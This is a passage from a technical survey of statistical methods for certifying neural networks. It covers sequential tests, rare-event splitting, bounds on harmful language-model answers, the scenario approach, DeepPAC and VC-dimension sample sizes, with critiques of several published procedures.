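A tester who may want to continue after the first attempt can divide δ among the attempts. For example, the k-th attempt can have a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)), which is δ/2 for the first and δ/6 for the second. These shares never add up to more than δ. The first attempt then needs 368 clean draws instead of 299, and the second needs 682 draws instead of 473, with at most one failure. *PRoA* (2022) tests black-box classifiers with an adaptive procedure inspired by adaptive concentration inequalities, bounds that hold at every sample size at once.

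PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, also divides δ among a series of tests, giving each a risk of δ/n when a run has at most n tests. The user chooses a threshold θ and a margin η. PROVERO returns "yes" if v is at most θ and "no" if v is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. A "yes" therefore certifies a tolerance of θ + η. PROVERO starts with tests that need few draws, such as checking whether v is far above θ. If these are inconclusive, it halves the interval and tests again. The last test compares θ with θ + η directly.

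This saves many samples when v is far from the threshold. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating the rate would take over 55 million samples, whereas PROVERO can reject a model with v = 0.3 after 4,246. In their experiments, PROVERO used 27, 74 or 687 times fewer samples than estimation, depending on the settings. It also gave answers for image networks with up to 50 million hidden units, on which ERAN, a formal verifier, ran out of time.

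However, the factor of 687 reflects the baseline's inefficiency more than PROVERO's efficiency. It comes from handwritten-digit networks with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, where PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average. By the paper's formula, a single test of θ against θ + η would need about 19,000. An exact binomial test that passes a network with at most four failures needs only 10,550. With θ this small, all of PROVERO's preliminary tests check for a high failure rate, so a good network must go through all of them before reaching the test that can pass it.

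### Failures too rare to sample

Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion at 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion random draws with no failures. Webb and colleagues estimate much lower rates with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for rare events. The method needs a score that measures how close an input comes to violating the property and is zero or above when the input violates it. For a classifier, the score can be the model's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one.

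The method starts with 10,000 ordinary draws and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first level, which an ordinary draw reaches with probability of about 0.1. The program copies the kept draws until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. It then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the new set and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. If nine rounds each keep a tenth and 30 per cent of the next set are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This takes about 90 million runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need over three billion draws on average to find one violation.

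On the car-collision network, splitting found a violation for every requirement known to have one, including the 8 that plain sampling had missed. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Thirty repeated runs gave nearly identical estimates, which agreed with those from plain sampling wherever violations were common enough for both methods to work.

This method has no finite-sample guarantee. The copies share ancestors and the random steps move them only gradually, so the later sets are not independent draws and the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply. The estimate is correct on average only if the program samples perfectly at every level and the score has a continuous distribution. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that real runs do not fully meet these conditions. They found that keeping a larger fraction in each round biased the estimates for rare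 events, and that colour photographs needed more steps than handwritten digits.

Suppose a classifier fails only when a certain small pattern appears in a corner of the image, and its score does not move toward failure as an input gets closer to that pattern. The surviving copies then gather around ordinary near-failures and may never find the pattern. Repeated runs can give similar estimates even when all of them miss it. When no violation exists, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a preset minimum. Any violation the program finds is real, but a reported zero is only an estimate and does not prove that no violation exists.

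Baluta and colleagues point out that, unlike PROVERO, this method does not let the user set the confidence of the answer. Tit, Furon and Rousset later turned splitting into a hypothesis test with guarantees for a finite number of samples (*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, 2021). Such guarantees generally assume perfect sampling at each level, so a user would still have to show that the random steps approximate perfect sampling closely enough.

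### Rare harmful answers from language models

A language model that picks its words at random may answer a prompt harmlessly thousands of times and harmfully once. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If every sampled answer is harmless, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero, because the sample is consistent with a model that never gives a harmful answer. A positive lower bound requires at least one harmful answer, and if one answer in ten million is harmful, finding one takes about ten million samples on average.

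A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a program can calculate it without waiting for the answer to appear in a sample. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. If the judge marks the beginning of an answer as harmful, and nothing that follows can make it harmless, the whole branch counts as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer, and this bound involves no δ.

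The tree is too large to search completely, so the program first searches where harmful answers seem likely. It computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and uses it as a direction. It then extends the partial answers that are fairly probable and close to that direction. A poor direction makes the search less productive but doesn't make the bound false. Unlike the plain sampling tests, the search needs access to the model's internals.

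Nazeri and colleagues ran four experiments, each with one prompt and a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. The settings differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and in how many of the most probable tokens it could choose from. Plain sampling found no harmful answers in any experiment.

| Experiment | Model | Clopper–Pearson interval (95 per cent) | Highest lower bound from guided search |
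|---|---|---|---|
| I | Phi-4 | 0 to between 0.247 and 0.284 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| II | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to between 0.038 and 0.052 | 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ |
| III | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to between 0.092 and 0.094 | 4.31 × 10⁻⁸ |
| IV | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to between 0.086 and 0.119 | 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ |

The upper ends are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete answers. An upper end of 0.264, the usual value for Phi-4, corresponds to 12 complete answers. The guided search found a positive lower bound in nearly every setting, but at the lowest temperature the bound was sometimes zero or as small as 10⁻²⁸.

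Two details affect how far to trust these figures. In the first three experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, which would also flag a refusal that mentions one of them. The sum is a valid lower bound only if the actual program removes each harmful branch after counting it, so that no branch is counted twice. The published pseudocode for the second half of the search omits this step.

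Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is true if the tolerance is zero. At a tolerance of one in a million, only the highest bound in the fourth experiment would rule out a certificate. A certificate needs an upper bound, which the search does not lower. To certify the model at that tolerance with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would still need about three million harmless answers to each prompt.

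## Fitting a bound on the outputs with the scenario approach

The sample maximum works as a limit because the tester fits only one number, but many claims about a network require fitting several. If a network outputs a position as two coordinates, an engineer may want the smallest circle that contains the position for all but a fraction ε of inputs. She fits the circle's centre and radius to the same outputs she uses to certify it, so the circle will contain all of those outputs even if it misses many new ones. The scenario approach gives the number of samples needed for such a fit to hold for new outputs as well.

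### From one probability constraint to N sampled ones

Let θ stand for the p numbers that describe the set, and S(θ) for the set itself. With f for the network and X for a random input, the engineer would like to solve a chance-constrained problem:

minimise the size of S(θ), subject to Pr(f(X) ∈ S(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε.

She cannot compute the probability, and even if she could, the values of θ that satisfy the constraint do not generally form a convex set, which makes the best one hard to find. A scenario program replaces the probability with N random draws:

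minimise the size of S(θ), subject to f(x₁) ∈ S(θ), …, f(x_N) ∈ S(θ).

If the size is a convex function of θ and the values of θ that each output allows form a convex set, this program is convex and standard software solves it reliably. The network can be arbitrarily irregular because the program uses only its outputs.

In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved how well the solution of a convex scenario program generalises. Let v be the violation probability of the fitted set, which now depends on the sample. Then

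Pr(v > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summing over i from 0 to p − 1.

The right side is the probability of at most p − 1 failures in N draws when the failure rate is ε. Fitting p numbers therefore takes as many samples as testing a fixed claim with p − 1 failures allowed. Setting a limit at the largest output fits one number (p = 1), and using the range from the smallest output to the largest fits two (p = 2). Split conformal prediction also has p = 1, because it fits one threshold.

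The theorem assumes that the program has exactly one solution. If ties are possible, the engineer needs to fix a tie-breaking rule beforehand.

### Why only p samples matter

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. A convex program with p decision variables has at most p support constraints. For example, the smallest circle around a cloud of points has three parameters, and two or three of the points determine it. Deleting all the other points would leave the circle unchanged.

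This gives a bound on the average violation probability. A new output falls outside the circle only if it would be a support constraint in the program with N + 1 outputs. At most p of those N + 1 outputs are support constraints, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them. So v is at most p/(N + 1) on average.

For a certificate, the engineer needs the whole distribution of v. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, give the argument for programs that always have exactly p support constraints. Take one group of p samples, solve the program for that group alone, and let v be the violation probability of the result. The full program has the same solution only if the other N − p samples all satisfy it, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−p). Exactly one of the C(N, p) possible groups determines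 the full solution, so

C(N, p) × the average of (1 − v)^(N−p) = 1.

The distribution of v for a group of p samples does not depend on N, and this equation holds for every N ≥ p. The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is Pr(v ≤ α) = α^p. The last step is to add up, over all groups, the probability that the group determines the solution and has v above ε. This total equals the sum in the theorem. If a program sometimes has fewer than p support constraints, the sum is an upper bound.

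Many papers use a simpler sample size that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

This formula is easy to compute but gives a larger sample size than necessary. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and p = 3, it gives 291 samples. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues replace the 2 with e/(e − 1), about 1.58, which gives 230. Using the theorem's own sum gives 159.

The shape determines p. For a network with n outputs, a ball has n + 1 parameters, a box has 2n and an ellipsoid of free shape has n(n + 3)/2. The ellipsoid has 65 parameters with 10 outputs and about half a million with 1,000. A more flexible shape can fit the outputs more closely, but it needs many more samples for the same guarantee.

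### A worked example with a flaw

Anderson and Sojoudi apply the method to a small network with 5 inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 units, and 2 outputs. Each input is uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1.1. They count an output y as safe if its safety level, a·y + b, is zero or more. They look for an ellipse that contains all the sampled outputs and whose lowest safety level is as high as possible, with an optional penalty on its size. They choose the ellipse's proportions and orientation separately, so the program has three parameters, two for the centre and one for the size.

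With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they draw 291 samples. Without a size penalty, the program returns an enormous ellipse with a safety level of 42.72. Their heaviest penalty produces an ellipse that fits the outputs closely and still has a level of 42.48, which they round down to report a safety level of 42 for at least 90 per cent of outputs. By the theorem's sum, 159 samples are enough for ε = 0.1, so their 291 would support a tolerance of about 0.056. An engineer who cared only about the safety level could fit that single number by taking the lowest level in a sample of 110 outputs, which has the same guarantee.

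Their second example shows why they fit the set and the safety level together. A tiny network turns negative numbers into zero, and its two outputs fill the upper half of a diamond centred at (1, 0). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so every possible output is safe. The smallest circle around the outputs has a radius of about 1 and reaches down to −1, into the unsafe region, so an engineer who judged safety from it would wrongly refuse the certificate. When the program also rewards safety, it chooses a larger circle with a higher centre, which stays in the safe region. Certification does not need either circle, however, because Anderson and Sojoudi fixed the safe region before sampling, and 110 safe outputs would be enough.

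The first example has a more serious problem. Anderson and Sojoudi take the proportions and orientation of the ellipse from the covariance matrix of the same 291 outputs. The theorem requires each sampled constraint to depend only on θ and one sample, but here, whether an output lies inside an ellipse of given centre and size depends on the covariance matrix, and so on the other 290 outputs. The count of support constraints is also wrong. Deleting an output from the middle of the cloud changes the covariance matrix and therefore the ellipse, so nearly every output is a support constraint. The theorem therefore does not cover this procedure, and Anderson and Sojoudi do not discuss the problem.

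The certificate is probably still true. The covariance matrix of two outputs has only three distinct entries, which 291 samples estimate well, and the 132 samples beyond 159 leave some margin. For a network with many outputs, the matrix has far more entries and can overfit the sample.

The engineer can repair the proof by estimating the covariance matrix from 132 of the outputs and fitting the centre and size to the other 159. The matrix then does not depend on the second sample, so the theorem applies with p = 3. She could instead let the program choose the whole ellipse. Finding the ellipse of smallest area is a convex problem with five parameters and needs 198 samples, so the original 291 would also be enough. As in the diamond example, however, the smallest ellipse may not have the best safety level.

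### DeepPAC: a simple stand-in for the network

The fitted object can also be a simplified copy of the network. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, introduced a tool called DeepPAC that does this. For an image with the correct label ℓ, the classifier is right as long as the score of each wrong label minus the score of ℓ is negative. Near one image, a network often behaves almost like an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. DeepPAC fits such a function to each of these score differences, along with a margin that covers the largest error on the sampled images.

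Their smallest example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two labels. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the four unknowns (three coefficients and the margin) require 2,182 samples by the simple formula. The fit gives

score difference ≈ −22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with a margin of 9.821.

The affine function is largest at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where it equals −10.51. Adding the margin gives −0.69, which is still negative, so DeepPAC certifies the network on this square. Finding this corner requires no search, because the sign of each input's coefficient determines which end of that input's range to use.

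This plan requires too many samples and too much memory for real images. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels and nine wrong labels, which makes about 7,000 unknowns. The simple formula then requires 1.4 million samples at the same ε and δ, and even at ε = 0.4 the program needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory. DeepPAC therefore works in stages. It fits a rough function for each wrong label, picks out the coefficients with the largest absolute values, and refits only those coefficients, using new samples. For very large images, it starts with blocks of pixels that share a coefficient and splits the important blocks into smaller ones.

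Finally, the tool holds all the coefficients fixed and fits only the margin to a fresh sample. This program has one variable, so 1,582 samples are enough by the simple formula and 688 by the exact one. The guarantee depends only on this step, so the earlier stages can use any shortcut. A poor affine function only leads to a wide margin and a refused certificate. Anderson and Sojoudi's ellipse needs the same correction.

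Li and colleagues compared the largest noise radius that DeepPAC and PROVERO would each certify on twelve networks that classify handwritten digits. They also ran the formal verifier ERAN to find a radius that is certainly safe, and the standard attack PGD to find one that is certainly unsafe. PROVERO's radius was mostly above 100 on a brightness scale of 255, well beyond the point where the attack succeeded. DeepPAC's radius mostly lay between those of ERAN and PGD. In a separate test on larger networks, DeepPAC's radius changed little when they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1.

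On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, Li and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet50, a network with about 25 million parameters, at a radius of 4/255. DeepPAC used 121,600 samples per image. With ten classes, it certified 30 of 50 images for one version and 29 for the other, in under half an hour each. With all 1,000 classes, it used a single score difference for the strongest wrong label, which is faster but less close to affine, and certified 10 and 6 of 50. They also ran it on a commercial image-recognition service. DeepPAC did not certify a photograph of a dandelion, and the input at the affine function's worst corner was a real failure, which the service labelled "sky".

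They call DeepPAC more accurate than PROVERO, but both tools guarantee only that the violation probability is at most ε, so a successful attack inside PROVERO's radius does not prove that radius wrong. DeepPAC is stricter because it also requires the affine function plus its margin to stay negative at corners of the perturbation set that random draws practically never reach. This makes its radius a better guide to worst-case behaviour, though not a guarantee of it.

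### Discarding outliers

A scenario program has to satisfy every sampled constraint, so one extreme output can make the fitted set very large. This is what happened to Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' circle when the inputs came from a Cauchy distribution. The remedy is to discard some samples, at a price. Suppose the engineer removes r samples and fits p parameters to the rest, and the fitted set violates every sample she removed. Margellos and colleagues give the bound

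Pr(v > ε) ≤ C(r + p − 1, r) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), where the sum runs over i from 0 to r + p − 1.

In the sum, each discarded sample counts as an additional parameter. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the engineer's choice of which samples to discard. With one parameter, this factor is 1, and the bound becomes the rule for discarding the largest outputs and using the next largest as the limit.

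With three parameters and five discarded samples, the factor is 21. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the required sample size rises from 159 to 290. If Anderson and Sojoudi had fixed the ellipse's shape beforehand, their sample of 291 would have been large enough to let them drop the five most extreme outputs. The engineer must choose r before seeing the data, or divide δ among the values of r she might use.

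She can also penalize each violation, so that the optimization determines which constraints are broken. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) gives an example in which a sequence of five inputs has to steer an uncertain system as close as possible to a target. With a heavy penalty, the solution kept the final distance within 0.15 for all 1,000 sampled systems. A lighter penalty reduced the limit to 0.07, but 18 of the systems exceeded it. The number of violations is known only after the fit, so a certificate can't depend on knowing it in advance.

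### Counting the support constraints afterwards

The same difficulty arises without any violations. A program with many parameters often has only a few support constraints, and the theorem with p in it then gives a needlessly weak bound. The engineer may not simply replace p with the number she observes, because that number comes from the same sample. "Wait-and-judge" bounds make the replacement legitimate. She solves the program, counts the k support constraints and finds the value of t between 0 and 1 for which

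(δ/N) × Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summing over m from k to N − 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation probability is then at most 1 − t. The factor δ/N roughly divides the risk among the possible counts.

Carè and colleagues use such a bound for a controller that steadies the sideways motion of an aircraft. Seven of the aircraft's physical parameters are uncertain, so they sample 2,000 combinations of values. The program searches for a controller and a limit on its running cost that hold for all 2,000. It has 18 free variables, so the original theorem gives a violation probability of at most 2.4 per cent at δ = 10⁻⁷. Only four of the samples were needed to determine the solution, and the bound based on that count is 1.53 per cent. The bound would have been 1.2 per cent if the designers had known beforehand that the count could never exceed four, instead of observing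 it after solving the program.

This way of counting also works for non-convex problems, where the number of support constraints can be much larger than p. Suppose a program finds the smallest positive number θ that the samples allow, and each sample forbids a short interval. A chain of 50 overlapping intervals can rule out all small values of θ. If removing any one of them would leave a gap that allows a smaller θ, all 50 are support constraints, even though the program has only one variable. A bound based on the observed count of 50 is still valid, whereas using p = 1 would give a false bound.

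Carè and colleagues explain that the theory now covers almost any rule that turns samples into a decision, provided the rule meets three conditions. The order of the samples must not matter. Adding samples that the decision satisfies must leave it unchanged, and adding a sample that it violates must change it. The engineer then looks for a small subset of the samples that leads to the same decision, and uses its size as k. She doesn't have to find the smallest subset, because the bound still holds with a larger k, though it is weaker.

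Anderson and Sojoudi's ellipse fails the second condition because adding an output inside the ellipse changes the covariance matrix, and therefore the ellipse. Ordinary neural network training also fails it, because almost every example shifts the weights a little. A solver for a non-convex problem may fail it too, if adding a constraint that its current solution already satisfies can lead it to a different local optimum. The closely related theory of compression sets deals with guarantees for trained models.

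### Checking a second property on the same data

After the fit, the engineer may want to know how often the solution meets a requirement that the program did not impose. The usual approach is to draw a test sample, but the post-design certification that Carè and colleagues published in February 2026 uses the original sample instead. The engineer counts the samples that determine the solution, plus any others that fail the new requirement, and uses the total as k in the wait-and-judge formula. The new requirement can be non-convex or otherwise difficult to handle, because she only has to check it on each sample.

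The proof enlarges the decision to include both the fitted solution and the number of samples that fail the new requirement. A new sample leaves both parts unchanged if it passes the old and new requirements, and changes at least one part otherwise. The enlarged decision therefore meets the three conditions, even though the new requirement was not used in the fit.

For the aircraft, the program guaranteed a cost of at most 12.04, except with a probability of 1.53 per cent. Carè and colleagues then asked how often the cost would exceed 80 per cent of that limit, or 9.63. A slightly stricter inequality, which guarantees the lower cost, failed for 71 of the 2,000 samples. Adding the four samples that determine the solution makes k at most 75, so the probability of exceeding 9.63 is at most 6.94 per cent at δ = 10⁻⁷. If 71 of 2,000 fresh samples failed, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about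 6.2 per cent. Reusing the data therefore raises the bound by less than one percentage point and avoids drawing another 2,000 samples.

In their second example, a controller must keep a pendulum upright, and the engineer wants it to settle quickly without swinging much. This requirement is hard to optimise directly, so Carè and colleagues solve an easier linear program that pushes the behaviour roughly in the right direction, then check the real requirement on the same 2,000 samples. It fails on 199 or 193 of them (the paper gives both counts), so the certified bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 13.9 or 13.6 per cent. When they allowed the pendulum to settle about 75 per cent more slowly, the count fell to 14 and the bound to 2.17 per cent.

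Each such bound applies to a requirement chosen without looking at the data. An engineer who tries four speeds and picks the one with the best bound must add up the four δs. Carè and colleagues do this in the steering example, where they check 100 cost limits at δ = 10⁻⁷ each. Together the bounds enclose the whole distribution of the cost, with a total risk of 10⁻⁵, and the results of a simulation with 100,000 new samples stayed within them.

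### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

An alternative to the scenario approach is to split the data in half, fit the set to one half by any method, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of failures in the other half. This does not require convexity, and the calculation does not depend on the number of parameters. The drawback is that the fit and the test each use only half the data. Here are four ways to use 291 outputs of a two-output network, all with δ = 10⁻⁵.

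| Procedure | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| Choose the ellipse's shape in advance, fit its centre and size to all 291 | 5.6 per cent |
| Fit the whole ellipse of smallest area to all 291 | 6.9 per cent |
| Fit shape and centre to 146, then set the size so that the ellipse contains the other 145 | 7.6 per cent |
| Choose the shape in advance, fit centre and size to 146, then count failures among the other 145 | 12.2 per cent with three failures |

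Three failures is a typical result for the last procedure. If three of the 146 outputs determine the ellipse, its average violation probability is 3/147, so about three of the 145 test outputs should fall outside. The chance that none do is one in eight, and even then the bound would be 7.6 per cent. The third procedure reaches 7.6 per cent every time, because it adjusts the ellipse's size to fit the second half instead of only testing the ellipse on it. DeepPAC adjusts its margin in the same way.

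Many methods of conformal prediction for several outputs split the data in this way, using one part to learn the shape of the prediction set and the other to set its size. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) does both on one data set with a single linear program. Its prediction sets are zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that can tilt to follow the correlation between outputs, whereas separate intervals for each output always form an upright box. The method places uncertainty inside the network's calculations, the linear program determines how large it has to be, and a scenario theorem provides the guarantee. In the experiments, the sets were smaller than those of standard conformal methods and covered a similar share of the test data.

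This saving hardly matters when new samples are easy to produce, as noisy copies of a photograph are. Anderson and Sojoudi used more than 48,000 new copies, about twice the number their strictest certificate had needed, to check the radii they had certified for digit classifiers. An independent test of that size is itself a certificate, and is simpler to defend. Fitting and certifying on the same data is worthwhile when samples are hard to obtain, such as recorded flights or answers that a person has to label, and when the fitted set has few enough parameters for the theorem to give a useful bound.

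## Certifying a whole family of claims with VC dimension

Carè and colleagues certified 100 cost limits on one sample by adding up the δs, and the same step works for any finite list of claims. Suppose an engineer has one network, one sampling distribution and 20 requirements, and wants to certify each requirement that shows no failures in the sample. A single requirement at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 takes 299 draws. With 20 requirements, the chance that at least one false claim passes by luck is at most the sum of the 20 separate chances (the union bound). She therefore allows each requirement a risk of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the zero-failure formula gives 597 draws. A million requirements would take 1,673 draws, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

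With 597 draws, she can look at the results first and then certify any requirement that was never breached. If she only wanted to certify all 20 requirements together, she could count a draw that breached any of them as a failure, and 299 draws without a failure would be enough.

Many useful families of claims are infinite. A tester may want a claim for every noise radius, or for every circle that contains the sampled outputs, and the union bound then adds up infinitely many risks. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) addresses the general problem of judging a whole class of events from one sample. It replaces the number of claims with the number of different results the claims can have on a finite set of points.

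### Counting the subsets a family can pick out

A sample shows only which of its points are in a claim's violation set, so two claims whose violation sets contain the same sampled points get the same result. Suppose the violation sets are intervals on a line and the sample has 10 points. An interval can contain any run of neighbouring points or none, so the infinitely many intervals give only 56 possible results, although the 10 points have 1,024 subsets.

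A family of sets shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the family contains the points in that subset and no others from the group. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest group that the family shatters. For intervals, d = 2. They shatter two points, since an interval can contain either one, both or neither. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

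Quadrants in the plane also have d = 2. Take all regions of the form "first coordinate below a, second coordinate at least b", for any a and b. If one of two points is lower and further left than the other, such regions can pick out either point, both or neither. With three points, consider the one furthest right and the one lowest down. Any quadrant that contains both of them contains the third as well. (If one point is both furthest right and lowest, no quadrant can pick it out alone.)

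*Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (Mustafa and Varadarajan, 2017) lists the VC dimensions of other shapes as 3 for discs, 4 for upright rectangles and n + 1 for half-spaces in n dimensions. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because a polygon can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle.

Sauer's lemma turns d into a count. A family with VC dimension d can pick out at most

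C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different subsets of m points, which is no more than m^d when d and m are both at least 2. For 10 points and d = 2 this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, exactly the number for intervals. For 1,000 points it is 500,501, whereas the number of all subsets has 302 digits. A family either shatters groups of every size or has a count that grows only as a power of m.

A certificate can fail when the family of claims has infinite VC dimension. Suppose the network's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, and the engineer encloses the sampled outputs in the smallest convex set that contains them. This set is a polygon whose corners are the sampled outputs, so a new output falls outside it with probability 1, however large the sample. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a finite VC dimension is also the essential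 condition for learning a class of concepts under any distribution.

### The double-sample proof

A finite sample is an ε-net for a family of sets if it contains a point from every set in the family whose probability is at least ε. If the sample is an ε-net for the violation sets, every claim with no violations in the sample has a violation probability below ε. This guarantee is uniform, meaning it holds for all claims in the family at once, so the tester may choose a claim after seeing the data.

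The proof bounds the probability that N random draws fail to form an ε-net. It uses a hypothetical second sample of N draws, sometimes called a ghost sample. If the first sample misses some set of probability at least ε, the second hits that set at least εN times on average, and at least εN/2 times with probability at least 1 − e^(−εN/8), which is close to 1 for the sample sizes of interest. Failure to form an ε-net is therefore only slightly more likely than the first sample missing some such set and the second hitting it at least εN/2 times.

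The second event is easier to bound, because it concerns only 2N points. Imagine drawing all 2N together and then splitting them at random into two halves. If a set contains k of the points, the chance that all k land in the second half is at most 2^(−k). By Sauer's lemma, the family picks out at most (2N)^d different subsets of the 2N points, so the union bound applies after all. It gives at most (2N)^d × 2^(−εN/2) for the second event. Dividing by 1 − e^(−εN/8), requiring the result to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the condition

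N ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2N) − ln(1 − e^(−εN/8))).

N appears on both sides of the inequality, so a computer has to find the smallest N that satisfies it. The last term is negligible in every example below.

### What the freedom to choose costs

For small ε and fixed d, the condition requires (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε samples, up to constant factors. A single fixed claim requires ln(1/δ)/ε, so covering the whole family adds a term of d ln(1/ε)/ε. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that, in the related problem of learning a concept, the number of examples must grow in proportion to d.

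The logarithm is also unavoidable for random samples. To hit each of 10,000 separate sets, each with probability 0.0001, a tester needs about 98,000 draws on average, because the last few sets take many draws to hit. A tester who could choose the points would need only 10,000. For some families, even choosing the points doesn't remove the logarithm. Hoshen and Samotij (2026), in *Optimal lower bounds for epsilon-nets for lines in the plane*, construct point sets for which every ε-net for straight lines needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) points, although the VC dimension is at most 2.

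The scenario approach avoids this logarithm because it certifies one solution instead of the whole family. Fitting the smallest circle to a network's two outputs requires 159 samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 990 under the ε-net condition with d = 3. With the larger number, the engineer may use any circle that contains all the samples, whether she found it with a poor solver, adjusted it by eye or chose it for its safety level.

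Unlike the scenario theorem, the VC bound covers Anderson and Sojoudi's ellipse, whose shape they took from the same 291 outputs that they used to certify it. Ellipses are defined by a quadratic inequality with six coefficients, so their VC dimension is at most 6, by a result that Mustafa and Varadarajan give for polynomials. However, the bound is too loose to be much use. With 291 outputs, it guarantees only that the ellipse misses fewer than about half of new outputs. Reaching the promised 10 per cent would take 1,745 outputs.

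An ε-net deals only with claims that have a clean record. If the tester wants to estimate the violation probability of every claim in the family to within t, the number of samples she needs is a constant times

(d + ln(1/δ)) / t².

This is the uniform convergence bound. Mustafa and Varadarajan describe how later work removed an extra logarithmic factor from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also states the same rate as a lower bound, so only the constant can be improved. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is the special case of half-lines, where d = 1 and the constant is known.

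An intermediate guarantee limits the error in each estimate to η times the true probability when that probability is above ε, and to ηε when it is smaller. This takes on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/(εη²) samples. For a moderate η, such as one half, that is far fewer than uniform convergence needs at the same small ε. The guarantee suits a tester who wants to accept claims with a few failures.

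### The complexity of the claims, not of the network

None of these formulas includes the network's size. If the network was fixed before sampling, the family consists of the violation sets of the claims about that one network, and d measures only how varied those sets are.

The VC dimension can be small even when the violation sets have extremely complicated shapes in the space of images. Suppose a fixed program computes two numbers for each image, and each claim says that this pair rarely falls in a particular quadrant of the plane. The quadrants can have different corners but all open in the same direction. To shatter three images, the claims would have to shatter the three corresponding points in the plane, which such quadrants cannot do. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2, however many pixels the image has and however large the network is.

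A broader family of claims requires more samples, even for a tiny network. For example, an auditor might look for any group of failing images that a linear rule on the pixel values can separate from the rest. Each such rule defines a half-space, and for colour images made of 3,072 numbers, half-spaces have VC dimension d = 3,073. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the ε-net condition then requires about 15 million images, compared with about 7,000 for the quadrants.

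Control engineers divide the problem in the same way. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats the system as a black box and uses samples to choose a barrier function, a function of the system's state that serves as evidence that the system will stay in a safe region. The sample size is

N ≥ (5/ε) × (ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)),

where d measures the family of candidate barrier functions. The dynamics of the system do not enter. A related paper, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), notes that a family that is linear in m parameters has a VC dimension of at most m.

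If a developer uses the sample to choose or train the network, however, the family must include the violation sets of every network the developer could have ended up with. The VC dimension of such a family generally grows with the number of weights.

### One sample for every pair of thresholds

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to image classifiers. It uses design (c), which runs a local robustness oracle on each fresh image. The network also outputs a confidence κ, the share between 0 and 1 that its output layer assigns to the predicted class, which is unrelated to δ. Each image becomes a point in a plane whose coordinates are its robustness (the distance the oracle returns) and its confidence.

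The guarantee takes confidence into account because no useful classifier can be robust at every input. Some images lie next to the boundary between two classes, and only a classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundaries. It is more reasonable to require that confident predictions be robust. For a threshold pair (ρ, κ), a counterexample is an image with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ. These counterexamples fill a quadrant of the robustness–confidence plane, so the family of all threshold pairs has VC dimension d = 2.

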